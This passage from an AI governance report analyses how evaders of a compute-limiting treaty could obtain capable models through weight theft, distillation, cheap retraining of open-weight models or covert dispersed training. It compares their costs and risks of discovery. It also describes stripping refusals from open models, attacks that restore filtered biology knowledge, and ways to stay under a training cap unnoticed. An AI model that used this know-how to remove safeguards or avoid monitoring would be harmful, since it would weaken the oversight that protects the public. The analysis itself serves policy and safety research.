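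AISI also warned that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

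Kimi K3 reduced that gap without closing it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the following results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

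Kimi K3 could complete many of the earlier stages of developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It never reached the final and most serious stage, which the leading models reached about half the time. Although it was the best open model of the summer, Kimi K3 would have been almost useless to an evader who wanted that skill, regardless of how far it lagged behind the leading models overall.

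Later figures point to a longer lag in some fields. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's research listing, *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3, then the leading open model on cyber, six to seven months behind. A September test of visual and spatial reasoning, based on furniture assembly, found a gap of about seven months. Open models look more competitive on ordinary coding and agentic work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made closed models commercially successful.

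A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The published fixes gave GLM-5.3 a head start, which may be why it succeeded at a kind of task where Kimi K3 had failed.

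Open models are also often cheaper to run. AISI calculates that a long simulated attack costs, at advertised prices, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though V4-Pro completes less of the attack.

### What OpenAI gained by retraining its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who can't pretrain such a model but has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker is fairly similar to the kind of evader who would find further training most attractive.

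They trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, mainly with reinforcement learning. They mainly compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The biology version learned to search the web while working on specialist problems. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and better use of the browser. The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even with training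 aimed at this weakness.

Cybersecurity training achieved even less. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model scored slightly higher on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other techniques added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

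The model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach. These are general weaknesses in long tasks. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning to improve the skills such tasks require, so training on a few more puzzles could add little.

This helps reconcile the study with the nine-point difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. V3 had received much less training in reasoning, so its developer had more to gain from further training. An evader who starts with a recent open model, which has usually had extensive post-training already, is closer to the position of OpenAI's researchers. It can expect to improve the model a lot at skills the original developer neglected, but only a little at those the developer worked on hard.

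OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it also used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their supporting software was simple, and that an attacker might do better by improving either.

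The result is also dated. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and o3 scores 147, while Kimi K2.6 scores about 152 without any hostile retraining. An evader can now download a model that is generally more capable than o3, which OpenAI used as its upper comparison. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly better than the last.

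Legitimate companies build on open models too. Perplexity, an AI search company, appears to have built its Deep Research product by adding web browsing to R1, through either fine-tuning or supporting software. The company got a reasoning model without paying for the pretraining. It has also published an "uncensored" version of R1. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to retrain every competing model, so they tested Deep Research to see how much browsing could add to somebody else's model.

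### Removing refusals and removing knowledge

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this cheaply. Wallace and colleagues used some additional training to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions. Most evaders wouldn't have to do this training themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes a security executive who says every open-weight model has a version without refusals. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a common name for such versions.

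Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is more durable than training the model to refuse. Refusal training mostly changes whether a model will use the knowledge it has, so a little retraining can undo it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to train the model on it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The team removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which excluded about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used in the last phase of pretraining, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and caused no visible loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

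The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models did not gain knowledge of biological threats.

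Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot of training, but the attack was small:

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 weights × 3.05 × 10^8 tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The further training took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original pretraining. The experiment rules out an easy and very cheap attack, but it doesn't show how well the models would resist someone with a hundred times as much text and computation. Finding that much relevant text could be harder than paying for the chips.

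An attacker can also supply the missing information with each question instead of changing the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking made this harder, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little when the attacker supplies the passage, since a person who can find it could read it themselves. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project that draws on hundreds of papers.

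The tests are also limited because they measured factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and models can sometimes guess the answers. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used subsets of questions whose answers were harder to guess, including one that listed no answer options.

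Milder filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the weight of several biological datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biological data hadn't been cut this way.

Filtering would probably be harder in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs much of the same knowledge as an ordinary programmer. Filtering out knowledge of viruses also does nothing about an evader who wants a generally powerful model and has no interest in biology, although a limit on training would affect that evader.

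### What a cap on further training would allow

The treaty's cap on further training is 10^23 FLOP. For a model that uses 32 billion weights for each token (its active weights), the formula C = 6ND gives:

D = 10^23 / (6 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 520 billion tokens

That is 26 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The figure would rise to about 780 billion tokens if the evader used adapters, which take four operations per weight. It would fall to about 390 billion with reinforcement learning, which takes eight operations per weight if regulators count the computation for generating attempts. That would still allow 39 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

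The table compares the cap with some of the training described above.

| Training | FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning 32 billion active weights on 20 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10^21 | 4% |
| Complete pretraining of one of those filtered models | 2.3 × 10^22 | 23% |
| From DeepSeek-V3 to the May 2025 version of R1 | 7 × 10^23 | 700% |
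| From Kimi K2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200% |

The cap would therefore block the kind of post-training that leading developers use to turn a general model into a much better one, as well as most of another pretraining run. Based on the same formula and Epoch AI's estimate of its training computation, Kimi K2 was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so another 520 billion would add only about 3%.

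An evader could make small changes many times over and stay well within the cap, such as removing refusals, specialising the model in one field or trying to restore filtered knowledge. It could also copy skills from a model that had already undergone compute-intensive training. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared with R1 would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of the cap, assuming 10,000 tokens per example.

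Computation under the cap is also cheap and easy to hide. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 16 H100s, which would not have to be registered, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The run would take about 28,000 chip-hours and cost about $56,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Real training would be slower, especially reinforcement learning, but even at a fifth of the speed it would cost less than $300,000. A regulator would have trouble spotting such a run or proving that a cluster of this size had trained past the cap.

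Memory could be a better obstacle than computation. Even at half a byte per weight, a single copy of Kimi K3 takes 1,400 gigabytes, which exceeds MIRI's registration limit, so nobody could run it on one unregistered cluster without shrinking it further. But gpt-oss-120b would fit easily. The registration rule therefore constrains evaders who want the largest open models more than those who can make do with smaller ones.

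The cap would work best against established companies, which keep records, employ many people and want to sell what they make. A company that advertised a much-improved version of an open model would almost certainly face questions about how it trained the model. The cap would need to apply to the total of successive runs on the same model, or a developer could exceed it overall while keeping each run below it.

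The cap would also need regular revision. If post-training followed the threefold yearly fall in computation that Scher and colleagues cite, improving V3 to the level of R1 would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, which is below the cap. The treaty is meant to slow the research that produces such reductions, but methods that developers have already published would remain available.

### Releases are permanent but may not continue

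Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards in every copy. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities. Better filtering can therefore protect only future releases, and an evader can use an older model with fewer gaps instead of a filtered one.

New releases are much less certain. In July 2026 more than 70 companies asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reports, but a developer can stop publishing weights even without a ban. Alibaba has released the weights of some of its Qwen models but offers others, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through a paid service, according to Epoch AI's records. A company may hold back a model because it is too dangerous or because publishing it would give away a commercial advantage.

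An evader who plans to stay a few months behind the frontier by downloading each new open-weight model depends on companies that may have good reasons to stop releasing them. If every developer had stopped after Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, evaders could have kept using that model indefinitely, but they would have fallen further behind with each new closed model.

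## Whether a copied model can be taken beyond the original

If an evader could never improve a copied model, they would have to pretrain a new one to get the most capable model in the world. This is the main remaining reason to pretrain in secret, since copying is less demanding in nearly every other way. For now it is a weak reason, because even Rahman's $3.8 billion dispersed run falls well short of GPT-5 in effective training.

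A halt on frontier training would make it much easier for a copier to get ahead. Without a halt, a thief has to improve its copy faster than the developer improves the original, with far fewer chips and staff. If a treaty stopped the developers, any improvement to a stolen frontier model would put the thief ahead. Someone starting from an open-weight model would be a few months behind the frontier, but would have as long as the halt lasted to catch up and pass it.

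### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that a student model can outperform its teacher. They trained a much stronger model on a weak model's labels, mistakes included. With a GPT-2-level teacher and a method that let the student's answers differ from the labels, a GPT-4 student performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The student did better because pretraining had already given it most of the ability, and the labels mainly specified the task. This is little help to an evader who wants to pass the frontier, because they have no stronger model to use as the student.

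Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher if a computer can check the answers. Programs that play Go became better than any human by playing against themselves, so their builders' skill at the game didn't limit them. Language models now get similar training on mathematics and programming. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this training gives them new abilities.

### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

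*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, from creation, which extends what the model can do at all. If reinforcement learning only elicits, there is a limit to how far it can improve a copied model, although that limit may be well above the model's everyday performance.

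*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a ceiling. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Each model attempted every problem many times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

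Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read an original model's answers to 25 hard problems it had solved and found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them. In one model they followed during training, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model distilled from R1's reasoning did better than the original at every number of attempts.

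Even pure elicitation could help an evader a lot. If a model succeeds only once in many attempts, the user has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Training the model to succeed nearly every time removes that need. All six training methods that Yue and colleagues tried left a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the trained model's success rate on its first attempt and the original's success rate within 256 attempts. There was plenty of unused ability, at least in models with little previous reinforcement learning, but a stolen frontier model has probably had much of its ability drawn out already.

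Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original failed however many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result. But the result may not carry over to a copied frontier model, which already knows much of what a model that small still has to learn.

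Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, blame the reward instead. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on a single problem from an American mathematics competition. Some runs rewarded only the correct final answer, while others also gave credit for any of five correct intermediate results. They repeated this with one version of the model that had already been trained on the answer and another that they had trained to avoid it. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that were correct.

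| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for final answer only | Credit for intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had studied the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour if the reward is detailed enough. The jump in success rate from 4% to 92% is impressive, but it doesn't really contradict the earlier study. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so by that study's measure it could already solve the problem before training. The model that had no successes before training still had none afterward, although it learned some of the intermediate steps.

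The detailed reward also depended on knowing the solution. An evader trying to get past the frontier could write such rewards for tasks with visible partial progress, such as making a program pass more of its tests. Writing one for a research problem that nobody has solved would be much harder.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains much of the disagreement by what a model can do before reinforcement learning. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but can't combine them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination, as long as the model occasionally gets one right. If some of the skills are missing, the model needs other training first. In experiments on three small models, Qu found that some models with every component skill learned nothing because they never produced a full solution to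 reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get them started.

This fits with *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which reports that models able to solve more problems in repeated attempts before reinforcement learning can generally solve more afterwards. An evader would therefore benefit from stealing or downloading the strongest model it could get, even if it planned to train the model much further.

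The results in *KARL* (2026) may be the most relevant to an evader, because they involve a larger open-weight model and long tasks. *KARL* used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air to search through documents. After three rounds, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the original's best in sixteen. On a search task that wasn't part of the training, it came close to Claude Opus 4.5.

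*KARL* presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than elicit existing ability. But in the earlier study, the original models overtook the trained ones only at far more than sixteen attempts. *KARL* also reports that 37% of the training questions that the original model had failed sixteen times became at least partly solvable. Some of that could be chance. A model that solves a question 2% of the time will fail all sixteen attempts 72% of the time, and another sixteen attempts by the same model would solve 28% of such questions at least once.

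An evader need only care about how much the model improves for a given amount of training, not whether the improvement counts as new. The improvement seems to be large on a narrow set of checkable tasks, but none of these studies shows the same for a frontier model across tasks in general. *KARL* makes it plausible that a specialist could bring an open model close to the frontier in one field, and perhaps past it during a halt.

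### Longer thinking in place of more training

An evader can also get better answers without changing the weights, by letting the model write more reasoning before it answers or make several attempts and combine them. This moves the cost from training to inference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give figures that allow a rough estimate of the exchange rate. They describe the amount of useful work a model does as

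effective labour = K × C^γ

K is the inference computation, C is the model's capability and γ says how much capability is worth compared with quantity. They express C as e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates from 2023 then imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. They also find that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e, which comes to 15 points for a tenfold increase. The extra inference that would make up for a tenfold shortfall in training is therefore

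10^(6.5γ) = about 9 to 90 times as much

A cluster of 16 H100s could run at most about 160 agents from a stolen model with a trillion weights. If the evader used extra inference to make each agent work as well as a model with ten times the training, the same chips could run only 2 to 17. That could suit someone with a few hard problems to solve, but not someone who wants to run a large workforce, because training is done once, while the extra inference is needed for every task.

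Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and models. The exchange also stops working at some point. In *KARL*, the search model improved as its limit rose from 10 steps to 200, then levelled off. Combining parallel attempts also helped, with diminishing returns beyond fifteen. A more elaborate search, guided by a second model that judged how promising each path was, reached 70.4% on a test where the search model otherwise scored 57%. These gains came from a model that had learned to use the extra time. More time doesn't help much if the model keeps making the same mistake, or if nobody can tell which of its answers is right.

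### A copied model as an AI researcher

A sufficiently capable copy might improve itself by doing AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the figure relies on ratings made by the company's own models. Anthropic has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in progress, so having AI lead a large share of research may not speed it up much.

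Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better models make researchers more productive, more productive researchers find more efficient training methods, and those methods produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself if the strength of the whole loop is greater than one:

return to research × productivity gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

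They set the return to research at one because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use the 6.5 again because they assume that better methods raise capability in the same way as more training computation. A model one point better on the index would then have to make research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, at a time when its models were about 16 points better than in early 2025:

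ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per point

That gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also expect the productivity gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

With a loop strength below one, research continues, but progress slows down if people and chips stay fixed. During a halt, an evader would be content with slow progress, since everyone who obeyed the rules would be making none. The figures come from Anthropic, where the model worked alongside many skilled researchers with a great deal of computation, and an evader who stole the same model would lack both.

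The shortage of computation would be the biggest obstacle, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Someone who copies a model benefits from all the experiments behind it, but has to run new ones to improve on it. Testing one idea at 1% of the scale of a 10^25 FLOP training run would keep an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s busy for about 73 days. Using thousands of AI agents to propose ideas would add to the number waiting to be tested without making the tests any faster.

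Smaller experiments use less compute but may miss the most useful ideas. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better pretraining methods improve efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to about 16-fold and 3.4-fold. In an extreme case, an evader could discover excellent methods but lack the chips to benefit from them.

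That may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. Companies that expect to have more chips every year have little reason to search for methods that work well with few. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system restricted to a fixed number of chips might discover how to make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. A halt would give both lawful and unlawful researchers a strong reason to look for such methods.

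Running more agents can't easily make up for the lack of experiments. The research group METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task human volunteers have also been competing on. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including chips for experiments. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that today's agents soon use up the easy ideas. A better model might have more of them, so this limit could move quickly.

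### Dispersed training after copying

Dispersed pretraining is inefficient mainly because distant sites must keep merging their changes to the weights. Reinforcement learning needs much less merging, because most of the machines run the model to produce attempts while a smaller group learns from the results. Kryś and colleagues explain that generating an answer takes one pass through the model for every token, whereas learning from the finished answer takes a single update pass. The ratio of generation passes to update passes can easily reach 1,000 to one, and the machines that generate answers only have to send back text and scores.

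An attempt of 10,000 tokens is around 40 kilobytes of text, which a home connection at 60 megabits per second uploads in about five milliseconds. The same connection would need eight days for one full exchange in pretraining a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but a copier never has to make that exchange.

The updated weights still have to reach every machine that generates attempts. Sending a full copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per weight, would take about 15 hours at 100 megabits per second. Meanwhile, the machines must either sit idle or keep using the old weights, which makes their attempts less useful. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that reduces this problem by sending only the changes to the weights.

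Companies and volunteers have both tried dispersed reinforcement learning. According to *AuroraRL*, the coding company Cursor spreads its training over seven regions, three with AI chips and four with ordinary processors. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model trained by volunteers around the world, who could join without approval. *Sharing is Caring* (Gensyn AI Team, 2025) presents a method in which participants train their own models and learn from one another's attempts. The company, Gensyn, tested it with thousands of machines.

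These projects show that the method runs, but they are weaker evidence of how good the resulting models are. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether dispersal was the cause, since poor methods have affected reinforcement learning results more generally. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil told Transformer in 2025 that researchers didn't understand this kind of training as well as pretraining, and that its effect on monitoring was highly uncertain.

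Dispersing the chips also doesn't reduce the computation required. With seven clusters of 16 H100s, repeating the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the May 2025 version of R1 would take about a year at a fifth of the speed Scher and colleagues assume, and would cost just under $2 million. This is similar to the hardware cost of Rahman's cheapest covert pretraining run, but it would improve a model that already had more than twice as much effective training as that run would provide.

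The evader would need to spend more to get past the frontier, because frontier developers have already done a lot of this training and each further improvement takes harder problems and longer attempts. Larger models would also be harder to use at small sites, since every machine or cluster that generates attempts has to hold a whole copy of the model. Kimi K3, for example, wouldn't fit on an unregistered cluster without heavy compression.

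## Which route different actors would choose

An evader who can copy a model and improve it will rarely need to pretrain one. The cost and risk of copying depend on who the evader is and how good a model they want. In the table below, "measured" means someone has done it and reported the result, "estimated" means the entry was calculated from published figures, and "guessed" means it rests on judgement.

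| | Covert dispersed pretraining | Weight theft | Distillation | Further training of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.6 million to $3.8 billion for hardware (estimated) | Up to $10 million an attempt for a leading state group, up to $1 billion for a state's top priority (estimated) | $1.6 million to $8 million for 16 million answers, plus training (estimated) | Under $300,000 to reach the treaty's cap; about $2 million to repeat DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 (estimated) |
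| Time | 4.5 months at present, up to two years under a treaty (estimated) | One year to several (estimated) | Six weeks to collect 28.8 million answers (measured); weeks or months of training (estimated) | At least 2.5 months on 16 H100s to reach the cap (estimated) |
| People | A handful for two sites, a large workforce for thousands (guessed) | 100 to 1,000 (estimated) | A small research team (guessed) | A small research team (guessed) |
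| Chance of discovery | Low for two sites, high for thousands (guessed) | Unknown, perhaps low for a top state (guessed) | High for a large campaign against an American company (guessed) | Very low (guessed) |
| Maximum capability | About a third of GPT-5's effective training, for $3.8 billion (estimated) | Same as the stolen model on the day of the theft (measured by its developer) | Near the teacher in some skills (measured), lower overall (guessed) | Four to eight months behind the frontier before further training (estimated) |
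| Chips to run one copy | One or two of the training sites (estimated) | About 16 H100s for a trillion weights (estimated) | One or two H100s for 70 billion weights (estimated) | One H100 for gpt-oss-120b, at least 18 for Kimi K3 (estimated) |

The chance of discovery in every column is a guess. Anthropic has accused four companies of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale, but nobody knows how many others it missed. There is even less evidence about how often theft of weights is discovered.

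### A rule for choosing

A sensible evader would rule out every route that can't reach its target by the date it needs the model. Among the rest, it would take the one with the lowest total:

total = K + p × L

K is the cost of the route, including failed attempts, p is the chance of discovery, and L is what the evader would lose if caught. For a company, L might be a fine and some lost customers. For a state that has signed a treaty, L might include the treaty itself, which is hard to price in dollars. The rule is therefore more useful for ranking routes than for calculating an exact cost.

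Suppose an evader in late 2026 wants to match GPT-5, one of the best models of the previous year. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, already scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. Downloading it costs almost nothing and is usually legal, so both K and p × L are close to zero and no other route can beat it.

Dispersed pretraining might also reach that level. Rahman's $3.8 billion run delivers the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of efficient training. If training methods have become three times as efficient since GPT-5, the same result would have taken 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP with the older methods, just short of the 6.6 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The evader would have spent billions of dollars to match a model it could download for free.

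Matching today's best model is much harder. Open-weight models are months behind, though an evader who can wait that long may still do best to download one. Distillation can narrow the gap in selected skills, such as agentic coding, but probably not in everything. Dispersed pretraining would fall far short. The remaining route is theft. If a state group spends $10 million an attempt and succeeds one time in ten, the expected cost is $100 million before any penalty, which many states could afford. A private group would have much worse odds and may find that no route can match the best model, in which case it would have to accept a weaker model or a later date.

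Penalties matter most when a company could use any of several routes. Suppose distillation saves a company $50 million compared with producing its own training data, and the company sees a 50% chance that a government will catch and punish it. Distillation is then worthwhile only if the punishment would cost less than $100 million. According to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July 2026 to respond to distillation that amounts to theft with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, an American export blacklist. Either could cost a large company far more than $100 million. But threats affect this calculation only if companies believe them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the United States had not yet put any of the Chinese developers on the list over distillation.

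The hardest goal is to pass the frontier during a halt. Suppose a treaty stops developers at a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of Grok 4. Rahman's largest run uses 24 times less compute. If methods improve by only 50% a year during the halt, as he assumes, closing the gap will take nearly eight years, and the run itself could take another two. If methods improve threefold a year, the historical rate, closing the gap would still take about three years.

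A copied model would start at the frontier or a few months behind it. Success isn't certain, because nobody has shown that further training can take a frontier model well beyond its original level across all its capabilities. But spending $100 million on a theft and a few million on further training is a much better bet than spending $3.8 billion and a decade on covert training.

### Waiting for training to get cheaper

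An evader can also do nothing for a while, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Waiting carries no penalty, and its only cost is going without the model in the meantime. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C_0 today will take only C after

t = ln(C_0 / C) / ln(r) years

The table below applies this to GPT-5, which took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It gives the time until training a model of that quality would take only 10^24 FLOP, which an evader could manage with two small sites and $1.6 million of hardware.

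| Yearly fall in computation | Where the figure comes from | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed for a treaty | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.8 years |
| 6-fold | Frontier models, distilled ones excluded | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | Best guess for all training | 1.8 years |
| 16-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 1 year |

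Most policy proposals use the threefold figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the amount of computation the same money buys grows about 1.3-fold each year as hardware improves. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability about 15-fold in two years.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They looked at three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability extra computation buys. On average, a model gained 0.168 points each time its training computation grew by a factor of e. Frontier models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computation didn't explain, which the team put down to better methods. The yearly saving in computation is therefore

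e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Plausible answers range from 1 to 50, mainly because the three families give quite different values for the effect of computation. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their figure may be too low for an evader willing to distill.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) counts such models. For each level of capability, it tracks the least computation anyone had needed to reach it and measures how fast that minimum fell. One example is a pair of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one was more capable and took about a tenth of the computation.

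The method is simple but very noisy. Some capability levels gave a twofold yearly fall and one gave a 30,000-fold fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A critic commenting on the post objected that developers may have trained newer models more heavily for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. The critic still thought threefold was too low for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year.

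Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Even so, the catching-up figures are probably more relevant than the threefold one to an evader who only wants to match an existing model. On those figures, GPT-5's level would come within reach of two small sites in a year or a year and a half. A covert run that took 740 days would finish after that, so an evader who started immediately could end up with a worse model than one who waited.

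All these rates, except the one assumed for a treaty, come from a period when companies spent more on research and chips every year. A halt would remove much of what made progress fast. Latecomers would also have no better models to learn from, which would remove one reason they catch up so quickly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

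Progress might slow even if researchers could still publish freely, because some methods save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, a new model design and a better balance between model size and data. The savings grew partly because developers used about four times as much computation each year. If they stopped scaling up, that part of the improvement would stop.

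Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a review of past advances and some small experiments. Three methods that help at any scale together cut the compute needed to train a model with 165 million weights by a factor of 3.5. The largest advances have cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only in large training runs. Josephson therefore expects hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it.

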